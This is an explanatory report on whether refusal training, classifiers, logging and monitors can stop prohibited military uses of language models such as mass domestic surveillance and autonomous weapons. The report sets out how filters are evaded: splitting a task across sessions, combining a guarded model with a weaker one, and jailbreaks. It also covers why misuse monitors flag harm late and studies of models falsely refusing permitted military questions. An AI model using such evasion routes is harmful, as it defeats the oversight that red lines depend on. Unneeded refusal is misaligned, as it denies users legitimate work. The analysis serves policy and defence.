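# Can software filters reliably prevent prohibited military uses of language models?

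## Prohibited military uses and the software meant to stop them

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and writes text in reply. After training on a very large body of writing, it can summarise, translate, answer questions, write software and, when connected to other programs, carry out multi-step tasks. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, and Claude, from its rival Anthropic, are among the best known. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

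Companies that make language models, known as providers, write usage policies that set out what customers may do with the models. OpenAI and Anthropic each name a few uses that they will not allow under any contract, their "red lines". For armed forces, these mainly cover mass surveillance of a country's own people and weapons that act without human control. A written rule works only as long as the customer follows it, but providers can also build software that refuses or blocks prohibited requests. OpenAI has presented such software as one of the main reasons to believe that the Pentagon will not cross its red lines. How well software can enforce these limits depends first on what the military asks the models to do and how closely prohibited requests resemble permitted ones.

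### What armed forces use language models for

Much of the work is reading and writing. An intelligence analyst may have several hundred intercepted messages in a foreign language and an hour to prepare a briefing for a commander. The model translates the messages, groups them by subject, lists recurring people and places, and drafts a page that the analyst checks against the originals.

Proposing targets is closer to the use of force, but the model still mostly handles text. Other software collects field reports, the output of programs that recognise vehicles in aerial images, and the positions of friendly units. The model receives this material and the commander's criteria (for example, that a site must be an ammunition store and at least a certain distance from any hospital), then returns a ranked list of targets with reasons. Where humans keep control, an officer reviews the list, and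 someone with the authority to approve strikes accepts or rejects each one.

In cyber operations the model may look for flaws in an adversary's software and draft the code that exploits them.

Soldiers usually use a model through a larger military system, not the provider's own website. A contractor such as Palantir, an American data-analysis company, builds the model into that system, which may write many of the requests automatically and show the user only the result. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, through such partner platforms in March 2025. A contractor and its system therefore often stand between the provider and the person whose conduct the provider's usage policy is supposed to govern.

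### What the providers prohibit

Anthropic bars military customers from two uses of Claude: mass surveillance of Americans, and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended.

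OpenAI listed three prohibited uses in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Two of them, mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons systems, resemble Anthropic's prohibitions. The third is high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI's example is "social credit" systems, which rate citizens and treat them according to the rating.

Nearly all other military uses are allowed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon had fewer restrictions than its commercial one and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), a report on a conservative news site about a later appeal ruling, adds weapons development to the list. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for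 research and engineering, described much wider limits in a CNBC interview on 20 November, which Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes. He complained that Anthropic forbids the use of its software for battlefield management and weapons development. Michael may have had the stricter commercial policy in mind. The court's findings are better evidence of the policy that applied to the Pentagon, since they rest on a record that both sides could contest.

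Because the providers permit many military uses, a filter (any automatic rule that blocks a request or an answer) cannot simply look for military subjects. It would have to distinguish permitted requests from prohibited ones that may be worded identically. The following pairs illustrate this.

| Task | Permitted form | Prohibited form | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising messages | Messages between foreign officers | Messages of American residents, collected in bulk | Whose messages they are |
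| Ranking targets | An officer examines every entry before anyone fires | A weapon takes the first entry and fires | What happens to the list afterwards |
| Scoring people for risk | An official reads the score with the rest of the file and decides | The score alone settles what happens to the person | Whether a human makes the decision |

The last column lists facts about the context of use: whose data it is, whether a person reviews the result, and what the result leads to. These facts usually do not appear in the text. The first two pairs concern both companies, and the third concerns OpenAI's additional red line.

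### The dispute of 2026

For some time the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, accepted Anthropic's limits. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept use for "all lawful purposes" ("all lawful uses" in some documents). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two red lines.

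In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered the department to put the clause in every contract under which it buys AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that bars a supplier from defence work and that the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin later remarked that the two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

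Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which he formalised on 3 March. Also on 27 February, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, accepting "all lawful purposes" while keeping control of its safety software. Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press obtained. The military had reportedly used Claude in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and it kept using the model after Trump's order, in the war with Iran.

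The government had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. It won in one and lost in the other.

In California, Lin ruled on 27 August that the first designation was unlawful. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system, and she found that Anthropic did not meet the definition. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism.

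The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The statute at issue, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. As National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, the majority held that a company manipulates a model when it trains restrictions into it, whatever its motive. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, accepted that Anthropic acted with noble intentions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the statute at threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not at an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

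Both rulings can stand because the two statutes are worded differently, but the judges also described the software differently, which matters more for the question of prevention. Judge Lin found that Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was "a purely contractual limit", which the company had no technical means to enforce. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Both descriptions are partly right, because whatever Anthropic trained into Claude remains in the model on a classified network, but Anthropic cannot see or control what happens there.

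The majority's evidence for enforcement is weaker than its wording suggests. It pointed to government requests that Claude had declined, which involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence, according to *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) in PJ Media, another conservative outlet. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that Anthropic later resolved the problems. Nothing in PJ Media's description indicates that the requests involved mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous killing. The refusals show that Claude sometimes declined ordinary intelligence work, but not whether it would decline the two uses that Anthropic prohibits.

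In the autumn a Pentagon spokesperson told MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". Michael made a narrower claim on 20 November. Asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he said it did not use it for war activities, for its supply chain or for the things Anthropic refuses to do. He may only have been speaking loosely in an interview, but his wording may also allow for the use of Mythos, an Anthropic model that is strong at finding software vulnerabilities. News outlets reported in April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, had started using Mythos while the designation was in force, and in May Michael described that model as a separate matter.

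On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to have either the same three judges or the full court reconsider the ruling. It mainly argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet answered the request.

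### One request through a safety layer

The safety layer is all the software meant to stop prohibited use, which OpenAI calls its "safety stack". In a commercial service it can have six parts, and one example shows how they work together. Suppose an analyst has a file of phone locations and text messages, and asks the model to name everyone who met a certain man more than twice and summarise what each of them wrote to him. Both providers allow this request if the file comes from a foreign garrison, but it is mass domestic surveillance if the file holds the records of a whole American city.

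The provider makes the first decision during training, months before the analyst types anything. It gives the model many example requests and rewards the answers it wants, including polite refusals where the usage policy calls for them. A refusal is the model's own learned decision not to answer. When the analyst's request arrives, the model reads the text the system supplies, which consists of the file, the question and any earlier conversation, and then answers in full, answers in part or refuses. Because it learned from examples and does not look up the rule, it can treat two wordings of the same request differently. Ordinarily only the provider can change how the model responds, and only slowly. A deployed Claude model is static, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found, and Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it.

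Training can also make a model too cautious, so that it refuses requests the rules allow. These are called false refusals. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, encountered them in 2025 when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

The operator's instructions come next. The operator is whoever runs the application, usually the contractor in a military system, and it writes a standing text that its software places ahead of every request. Users normally do not see this text. It might confine the model to logistics, or state that the users are cleared analysts who handle violent material as part of their job. The instructions shift the point at which the model refuses, but only within limits that the provider set in training. The model cannot independently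 check whether the claims in them are true. The contractor can rewrite the instructions in minutes and does not have to tell the provider unless the contract or the service requires it.

The analyst's request may then pass through a classifier, a separate program that judges whether a text is prohibited. It is often a smaller language model, and its provider trains it on examples of allowed and forbidden requests. It reads the request, perhaps with some of the conversation before it, and returns a score. If the score is above a threshold, the system blocks the request or flags it for review. Whoever runs the classifier chooses the threshold and can adjust it without changing the model.

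The choice of threshold matters a great deal when prohibited requests are rare. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, 100 of them prohibited, and its classifier catches 95 per cent of the prohibited requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It flags 95 prohibited requests and 9,999 permitted ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. The operator can raise the threshold to flag fewer permitted requests, but the classifier will then miss more prohibited ones. These figures are invented, and a good classifier for a narrow subject may do much better, but every operator faces the same trade-off.

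If the request gets through and the model answers, a second classifier may check the answer, often alongside the request and while the model is still writing, and can stop the answer partway through. This check is useful because people sometimes disguise what they ask, and the answer can reveal what the question concealed. An input that gets a model to give an answer its safeguards were meant to prevent is called a jailbreak. In the analyst's case, the second classifier would check a list of names with a summary beside each. It might detect American addresses, but it would have no information about who reads the list or what they do with it. As with the first classifier, whoever runs it can adjust it.

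The system may also log each request and answer, along with the scores, the time and the account. Reviewers, or programs they use, can then search weeks of use for patterns that no check on a single request would reveal, such as ten thousand queries in a month about people's contacts, each concerning a different resident of the same city. They judge whether something has gone wrong only after the model has answered. Whoever holds the log controls this review, and on a classified network that person also needs a security clearance.

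The last step is suspension, in which the provider closes an account or cuts off a customer. The provider usually bases this decision on an earlier review and the contract, without examining new text. Suspension also requires the provider to control access to the model. A provider can stop serving a customer when the model runs on its own servers, but it may have no way to shut off a copy running inside the customer's network.

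Not all military deployments include all six parts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Claude Gov keeps some of the training and has a limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts, and it cannot alter the model or shut it down after delivery. If the analyst's request went to Claude Gov, the only safeguard in Anthropic's software that could stop it would be the model's own refusal. OpenAI describes a fuller arrangement, in which it runs the model in the cloud with classifiers that it can update. The account of Claude Gov carries more weight because it is a court's finding on evidence that the government did not rebut, whereas OpenAI is describing its own contract.

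### What it means to prevent a use

A provider that claims software will prevent a prohibited use may have any of three aims in mind, and each requires different evidence.

To block a prohibited use, the software has to recognise the request before an answer reaches the user. It has to do this every time or nearly every time, because one answer may be enough for the person asking. Refusals and classifiers are both meant to block requests. The natural way to test them is to send prohibited requests and count how many get an answer, then send permitted requests and count how many are refused.

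Detection means that a prohibited use may happen, but someone finds out. It allows slower, more careful judgement and lets reviewers compare many requests. It fails if nobody reads the log, if the only reader is the party that broke the rule, or if discovery has no consequences. Detection may come in time to stop most of the harm from a search of private records, but once a weapon has fired, it can only help prevent the next case.

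The third aim is to make a prohibited use harder. A filter that a determined user can defeat may still delay that user by a week, force the use of a weaker model, or require the help of a colleague who might object. A provider that claims only this much should be able to say how much time or expense its safeguards add, and for whom.

Public statements tend to mix claims about blocking prohibited uses with claims about detecting them. When asked whether its agreement would let the Pentagon power autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans, OpenAI replied in both cases, "we are confident that this cannot happen". That is a claim about blocking, and OpenAI based it on software together with contract language, existing law and its own staff. The same announcement said OpenAI's set-up would let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. That is a claim about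 detection, and it could be true even if the claim about blocking were false.

### Whom the filter faces

The same filter can work well against one person and fail against another. Three cases cover most of the ground.

An honest user wants to stay within the rules but may not know exactly where they lie. The analyst with the phone records might not realise that the file includes Americans, and a refusal or warning helps because the analyst will stop and check. Amodei's concern that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended also applies to honest users. A filter for these users does not have to withstand attempts to get around it. Its main drawback is that it sometimes refuses legitimate requests, which can be serious in military work. A commander who cannot rely on getting an answer may stop using the tool, or may be without it when it is needed. The D.C. Circuit's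 majority accepted this worry as a reason for excluding Claude.

A filter that rule-breaking users sometimes get past is still useful when their own institution wants to catch them, because each attempt leaves a record that someone has a reason to read. For example, an analyst might use a military system to track a former partner. He knows that both the provider and his superiors forbid this, so he may disguise the request or try a jailbreak. But his institution can keep logs he cannot erase, limit the files he can open and punish him afterwards.

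The hardest case is an institution that has decided on the use. The order comes down the chain of command, government lawyers have concluded that it is lawful, and nobody needs to trick the software. The institution can have its contractor rewrite the operator's instructions, hold the logs itself, or ask the provider for a model with fewer restrictions. If the provider declines, the institution can turn to a competitor. Hegseth told Amodei in February that the department had many other vendors, none of whom had raised Anthropic's concerns.

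The dispute does not prove that the Pentagon had made such a decision. A customer may insist on "all lawful purposes" because it objects on principle to a supplier's veto, and OpenAI reported that the department regards mass domestic surveillance as illegal and was not planning it. Still, the red lines apply to institutions at least as much as to individuals. Amodei had argued in a January essay for firm limits against the abuse of AI within democracies, and a lone analyst could not commit abuse on that scale. Refusal training and classifiers came to the military from commercial products. There, the person to be stopped is usually a single customer, and the provider owns the servers, reads the logs and can close the account.

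## What a filter can infer when it cannot see how an output is used

The text that a filter checks seldom includes the context of use. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*, Amodei's memo named three facts that a model lacks: whether a human is in the loop, whether the data come from Americans or foreigners, and whether customers agreed to share the data or someone bought them "in sketchier ways".

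The argument predates the dispute and applies well beyond armed forces. Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, made it in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2024. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends someone a link to a page that steals passwords. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open the link, as ordinary office emails do. The page behind the link makes the email malicious, but the model never receives that page. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, at the points where attackers use its output. Email scanners already provide this kind of defence against phishing.

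They allowed for exceptions such as child sexual abuse imagery, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a model can refuse it on the content alone. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that blanket statements do not help, because some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the deployment. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. For the red lines, the disagreement is about how many prohibited military uses resemble the exceptions rather than phishing.

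Narayanan and Kapoor's remedy, placing defences where outputs are used, is harder to apply to armed forces than their diagnosis. A company scans incoming email because it wants to stop phishing. But a model's answers to a military customer go into that customer's own systems, where nobody can add a defence without the customer's consent.

### Three facts outside the text

A filter can hardly tell from a request whether a person will review the result, because the review has not happened yet. A request for a ranked list of targets in a machine-readable format does not show that the review will be skipped, since a program that displays the list to an officer needs that format too. The contractor's system could record who opened the list, how long they spent on it and which entries they struck out. Those records would help with detection but not with blocking, because they would appear only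 after the model had answered. They also would not show whether the officer weighed each entry or simply clicked through, which only the customer could find out. A standing rule that someone must review the list does not settle the matter either, because the rule could change. Amodei pointed out in his memo that Hegseth can, on his own authority, change the Pentagon's policy on human involvement in firing weapons.

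Phone numbers, street addresses and coordinates often give some indication of whether data concern Americans. A model could notice, for example, that most of the phones in a file are in Ohio overnight. But many Americans live abroad, many foreigners live in the United States, and a file may identify people only by a device number. The customer's database could label each file, but even an accurate label can mislead. An analyst could truthfully label a file as foreign intelligence even if it contained Americans' communications. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which covers the surveillance of foreigners abroad, also lets the government collect the communications of thousands and potentially millions of Americans without a warrant, as Tech Policy Press points out.

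A filter has the least chance of inferring how an agency obtained its data. A location history that a phone company handed over under a warrant can have the same columns as one bought from a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal information. The agency would have a contract or catalogue entry for each purchase and could share that information with the filter, but it would control what it shared.

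The origin of the data was also a major issue in the dispute. Fortune (2026) reported that experts were concerned about a legal gap that lets the authorities buy commercially available data on Americans. Tech Policy Press says military and intelligence agencies are increasingly making such purchases. Michael wanted Anthropic to allow the collection and analysis of commercial bulk data on Americans, such as their locations and web browsing, according to New York Times reporting quoted in Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*. Amodei told his staff that the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted one phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data".

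To enforce OpenAI's revised contract, a filter would also need to know the user's intent. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said the new clauses prohibit "deliberate" tracking of Americans, including with purchased data. Two analysts could send the same request about the same file, one looking for Americans and the other finding them by accident, and a filter that sees only the request and the file could not distinguish them.

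### The smallest possible number of errors

The context argument has an exact form. Suppose that a filter receives many requests with the same text, where "text" means everything the filter reads, and that a share *p* of them is prohibited. A rule that reads only the text has no basis for treating one of these requests differently from another. If it allows them all, it errs on the share *p*. If it blocks them all, it errs on the remaining share, 1 − *p*. The smallest share of errors it can achieve is therefore

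min(*p*, 1 − *p*).

Blocking requests at random does not help. If a share *p* of requests is prohibited, a filter that randomly blocks a share *q* of all requests misclassifies, on average, a share *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q* of them. This error rate always lies between *p*, the rate from allowing every request, and 1 − *p*, the rate from blocking every request.

For example, a military system might send 1,000 identically worded requests for the model to write a query that matches names across two datasets, which stay in the customer's database. In 300 cases the query serves mass surveillance of Americans, and in 700 it serves permitted work. A filter that allows everything lets through 300 prohibited requests, while one that blocks everything stops 700 permitted ones. Blocking half at random produces about 500 errors, letting through about 150 prohibited requests and stopping about 350 permitted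 ones. Allowing everything produces the fewest errors of any rule, but it prevents none of the prohibited uses.

A more capable model would face the same minimum, because better judgement cannot supply a missing fact. It could do better only by finding a clue in the text that a weaker model had overlooked, and then the requests would not count as identical.

Counting errors treats a missed prohibited use and a false refusal as equally bad, which few people would accept. Let a missed use cost *m* and a false refusal cost *f*. Allowing all 1,000 requests then costs 300*m*, and blocking them costs 700*f*. Blocking becomes the better choice once *m* is more than about 2.3 times *f*. In general, it pays to block when

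*m*/*f* > (1 − *p*)/*p*.

If a filter cannot distinguish between 300 requests for mass surveillance and 700 permitted ones, it must allow or block all 1,000. If one missed case of surveillance is as bad as ten false refusals, allowing them all is as bad as 3,000 false refusals, while blocking them all causes 700. When only one request in a thousand is prohibited, a missed use has to be worse than 999 false refusals to justify blocking. A provider and the Pentagon could agree on the share of requests that are prohibited and still disagree about what the filter should do, since one may worry more about surveillance and the other about a commander left without an answer. In practice, they would not know that share, because they cannot count prohibited uses that nobody has recognised.

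Narayanan and Kapoor encountered this trade-off when a reader corrected their essay. They had listed intimate images made without the subject's consent among the exceptions, but a model has no information about whether the subject consented. Many developers sensibly block all nude images anyway, because they consider the loss of legitimate uses acceptable. Blocking all emails would be absurd, though, and matching names and summarising messages are much closer to email in this respect, since intelligence analysts do both all the time.

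### Prohibited uses that would be visible

The minimum is high only when permitted and prohibited requests look alike. The wording of some requests would reveal a prohibited use, and a competent filter could block many of them. An instruction to list everyone in an American city who attended a protest, and to keep the list up to date, reveals both the population and the purpose. The operator's instructions for a social credit system might state its decision rule, for example that anyone who scores below 40 loses a benefit without referral to an official. A request for software that sends the model's first choice of target straight to a weapon would reveal that this part of the system has no approval step, although another part might.

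Volume can reveal other cases, such as several hundred thousand summaries that each concern a different American address. Timing can contradict a claim of human review. An officer who receives 50 target lists an hour, each with 40 entries, has less than two seconds per entry. If the weapon system reports a strike one second after the model delivers a list, nobody read the list. Detecting these patterns requires records from many requests, and checking the timing of a strike also requires data from the weapon system.

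### Splitting a task

Large organisations routinely divide work. One office may standardise the names in a dataset, another match them with a second dataset and a third write up the results. A prohibited project can therefore reach the model in pieces even if nobody is hiding anything, and each piece resembles a much wider range of permitted work than the whole project does. Suppose the 300 prohibited projects in the example each begin with a request to tidy a list of names, and the filter receives 10,000 such requests. The prohibited share falls from 30 per cent to 3 per cent. Blocking these requests is then worthwhile only if a missed use is at least 32 times as bad as a false refusal, up from 2.3 times.

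People who do want to evade a filter can exploit the same weakness. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argued in *LLM Censorship* that a user who knows how the parts of a prohibited answer fit together can collect them from separate, permitted answers. A filter that checks one exchange at a time has no access to the others. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives the example of people who used a model to help get remote jobs under false identities. They asked for individually harmless things such as cover letters, and the provider could have recognised the scheme only by comparing many users' requests.

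Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured the effect by giving nine commercial models two harmful civilian tasks, one concerning phishing and the other an incendiary device, and varying only how the parts of each task arrived. On average, attempts succeeded 18.7 per cent of the time when all the parts came in one prompt, 26 per cent when they came one after another in a single conversation, and 37.4 per cent when each went to a fresh session. Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures when the tasks were split. The experiment was modest, with 20 runs for each combination of model, task and method, and the researchers counted an attempt as successful if it met half the items on a checklist. Two of the models did not become meaningfully more vulnerable when the task was split. The results support the general claim that splitting a task can hide its purpose, but they give no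 basis for estimating how often this would happen in military work.

A filter on one model can also miss misuse that involves several models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found that people could produce hacking scripts, manipulative posts and other harmful material much more often by combining models than by using any one alone. A strong, well-guarded model can do the difficult but harmless part of a task while a weaker model with fewer restrictions does the rest. The strong model never produces anything harmful, so even a perfect filter on its answers would find nothing to block.

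The Pentagon can choose among models with different restrictions. In February, Albergotti (2026) reported in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that Google and xAI had accepted "all lawful uses" for GenAI.mil and removed some restrictions from their models, while OpenAI was supplying ChatGPT there with its standard restrictions. Each provider can examine only the requests that reach its own model.

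### Theoretical limits of filtering

Glukhov and colleagues tried to prove that filters judging a text by its meaning must fail, however good they are. When the text is a computer program and the rule concerns what the program does, no general method can judge every program correctly. This follows from Rice's theorem, a result about what computers can decide. The theorem assumes an idealised computer with unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to real machines, but the long struggle to detect computer viruses suggests that the practical problem is also hard.

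The second result covers texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can follow any instruction to express its answer in another form, that the user may know how to recover the original answer, and that the filter examines the answer without information about which form the user chose. Any harmless-looking answer might then stand for a prohibited one, so a consistent filter has to allow every answer or none.

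Neither result rules out useful filters. Real models do not follow every instruction perfectly, and the researchers acknowledged that the second result does not strictly cover a filter that reads the request and the answer together. They did not consider filters that examine the model's internal workings. They also acknowledged that splitting a task does little to help a user who does not already know how the parts fit together. A provider could avoid most of the difficulty by allowing only requests and answers it had approved in advance, but this would make the model much less useful.

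Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) used cryptography to reach a related conclusion in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They assumed that the filter has much less computing time than the model it guards, that its designers can query the model but not inspect its internals, and that some puzzles cannot be solved faster than a set time. Under these assumptions, they proved that for some models, no such filter can distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones. They also proved that for some combinations of model and standard of harm, no efficient filter can recognise the harmful answers, even if it has more computing time than the model.

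A proof that such models exist does not mean that any model in use is one of them. Ball and colleagues conceded that their model behaves in a contrived way, but argued that it is still relevant because weaknesses that first looked artificial have later led to real attacks, including a theft of more than $60 million in cryptocurrency in 2016. That is a good reason not to promise that a filter will always work, but it does not indicate how often a deployed filter would fail. Their assumption that the filter cannot inspect the model may hold for a contractor that puts its own filter around another company's model, but not for a provider that filters its own.

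The theorems concern users who conceal what they ask for or receive, but the context argument applies even when everyone writes plainly and the filter interprets every word correctly. Ball and colleagues concluded that a system's judgement has to be part of its intelligence and not left to a separate filter. This would not solve the military problem, because the model would still have no information about who bought the data.

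### Who would supply the missing context

Extra information can greatly reduce errors if it is accurate. Suppose each of the 1,000 name-matching requests has its data labelled as foreign or American. Of the 600 labelled foreign, 30 are prohibited, and of the 400 labelled American, 270 are. A filter that allows the foreign group and blocks the American one misses 30 prohibited requests and wrongly stops 130 permitted ones, perhaps checks of the army's own staff records. It stops nine-tenths of the prohibited uses and makes 160 errors, compared with 300 if it allowed every request. If the customer labels all 1,000 requests foreign, the filter allows them all and misses all 300 prohibited ones.

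Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, developed a commercial version of this idea. He observed that safety systems already try to infer who is asking and why, but they rely on what the user typed, which the user can make up. He proposed that providers refuse sensitive questions by default and answer them only for users who have passed an outside check, such as identity verification or a biosafety certificate. He estimated that even a crude version covering every question about pathogens would inconvenience users on only 0.85 per cent of queries. The equivalent rule in an intelligence agency would cover much of the daily work.

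The larger difference is that a biologist has to get the certificate from someone else, while a military analyst gets his clearance and assignment from the same institution that may have ordered the prohibited use. Checking credentials would therefore stop an intruder or a colleague from another unit, but not the analyst. Digital signatures on data labels have the same weakness, because they can prove which office issued a label and that nobody altered it afterwards, but not that the label is true. An independent court or inspector could vouch for the labels if it had access to the underlying records and the customer could not overrule it.

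Labels and credentials are more trustworthy when the customer wants the filter to work. Mieke Eoyang, a former Pentagon cyber policy official, argued in Defense One's *Military AI needs guardrails* that the armed forces need safeguards for their own protection. Her examples include a disgruntled service member who asks for a plan to get around security and sell classified data, and someone who prepares a ransomware attack from military infrastructure. In these cases, commanders have good reason to give the filter accurate information about the user's duties and permissions.

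#### Records of what the model does

A model that works as an agent carries out a task in several steps and calls other programs along the way. It may query a database or send a message, and each call can leave a record. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested whether monitoring programs could detect misuse from such records. It compared 17 monitoring set-ups using about 6,200 transcripts, many of which a language model had written. Given one harmful and one harmless transcript of a split-up task, monitors that judged the agent's actions would rank the harmful one as more suspicious about 95 per cent of the time.

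The monitors did much worse at flagging the harm at the right moment. Pramod and colleagues gave credit only if the first warning came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. Every monitor performed poorly by this measure on split-up tasks. Pramod and colleagues also cautioned that benchmark results probably overstate safety, since real adversaries can invent methods the test does not include.

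In a military system, a record of the programs the model calls could reveal facts that a request leaves out, such as which database the model searched. But the contractor builds and names those programs. A program called "submit for review" might show a target list to an officer or send it directly to a weapon, and the model's side of the record would look the same. To know what the calls did, a provider would have to inspect the connected system, and inspect it again after every change.

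#### Review across sessions

Narayanan and Kapoor thought it far easier to identify misuse afterwards than to build safety into a model. An investigator can study hundreds of requests from one account and may also find evidence elsewhere, such as a disinformation campaign that used the model's texts. Isak and Dressman found support for this in tests on 336 scenarios. Their system, which pooled what each user had obtained over time, caught 75 per cent of the attacks, compared with 44.6 per cent for a detector that judged each session separately. Most alarms from both systems were correct.

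Their system depends on two conditions that a military deployment may not meet. It groups sessions by user ID, and the researchers assumed that attackers would not spread their work across accounts. An institution spreads work across accounts when it assigns tasks to different people, and a contractor's system might send everyone's requests through one account, mixing thousands of unrelated tasks. The system also compares what a user has obtained with a list of components that experts wrote in advance for each type of attack. A list for mass surveillance would contain translation, name matching and summaries, which lawful intelligence work also uses.

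Review also depends on who holds the records. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit in April that it cannot see Claude's classified use. Any review would therefore fall to the customer. OpenAI bases its claim to independent verification partly on updating its classifiers, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*, and also plans to involve staff with security clearances. Updating a classifier changes how it judges text but gives it no information about the data or how the answer is used. The staff could find this out if they are allowed to ask where a dataset came from and follow an answer to its final use. If they see only the prompts and answers, they face the same limits as the classifier.

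#### Models limited to one task

A provider could avoid some of these problems by supplying a model with limited capabilities. Wybitul considered separate models for users with different permissions and judged them hard to defeat, since users cannot extract knowledge that a model does not contain. He also thought them impractical, because a provider might have to train and maintain dozens of versions. The provider would at least decide before delivery what the customer's model can do, and would not have to trust the customer's account of each use.

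Such limits enforce some red lines better than others. A model that can only answer questions about vehicle maintenance is of little use for choosing targets, and the provider can test this before delivering the model. Mass surveillance is harder to exclude because it consists of ordinary office tasks. A model built only for translation would translate an American's private messages just as it would a foreign officer's. The Pentagon is also buying general-purpose models because they can do many jobs, and Albergotti argued that such software would be difficult to secure against misuse even if the providers could dictate the terms.

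## How often models refuse military questions

Missing context limits what any filter can achieve, but a model can also misjudge a request whose meaning is clear. Two studies from 2026 counted how often a range of models refused questions that a soldier might legitimately ask. Most models in the first study refused more than half of the questions, while every model in the second refused less than 2%.

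### Questions from veterans

In the first study, *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (March 2026), FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues tested 31 public models and three military ones. The researchers all work for EdgeRunner AI, which sells language models for military use.

The main test consists of 221 questions that US Army veterans wrote without AI. The principal author had spent 20 years in the Special Forces. The questions had to be realistic and common, but also ones that current models were likely to refuse. The results therefore cover the most sensitive part of a soldier's work, and someone who mainly asks about spare parts would probably see far fewer refusals.

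The researchers added two larger sets of questions written by language models. For the first, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b produced questions in 62 categories, from logistics to nuclear strategy. After the team removed near-duplicates and requests for illegal activities, 1,047 remained. For the second, three different models wrote variations on the veterans' questions and scored the results, and the team kept the best 1,500.

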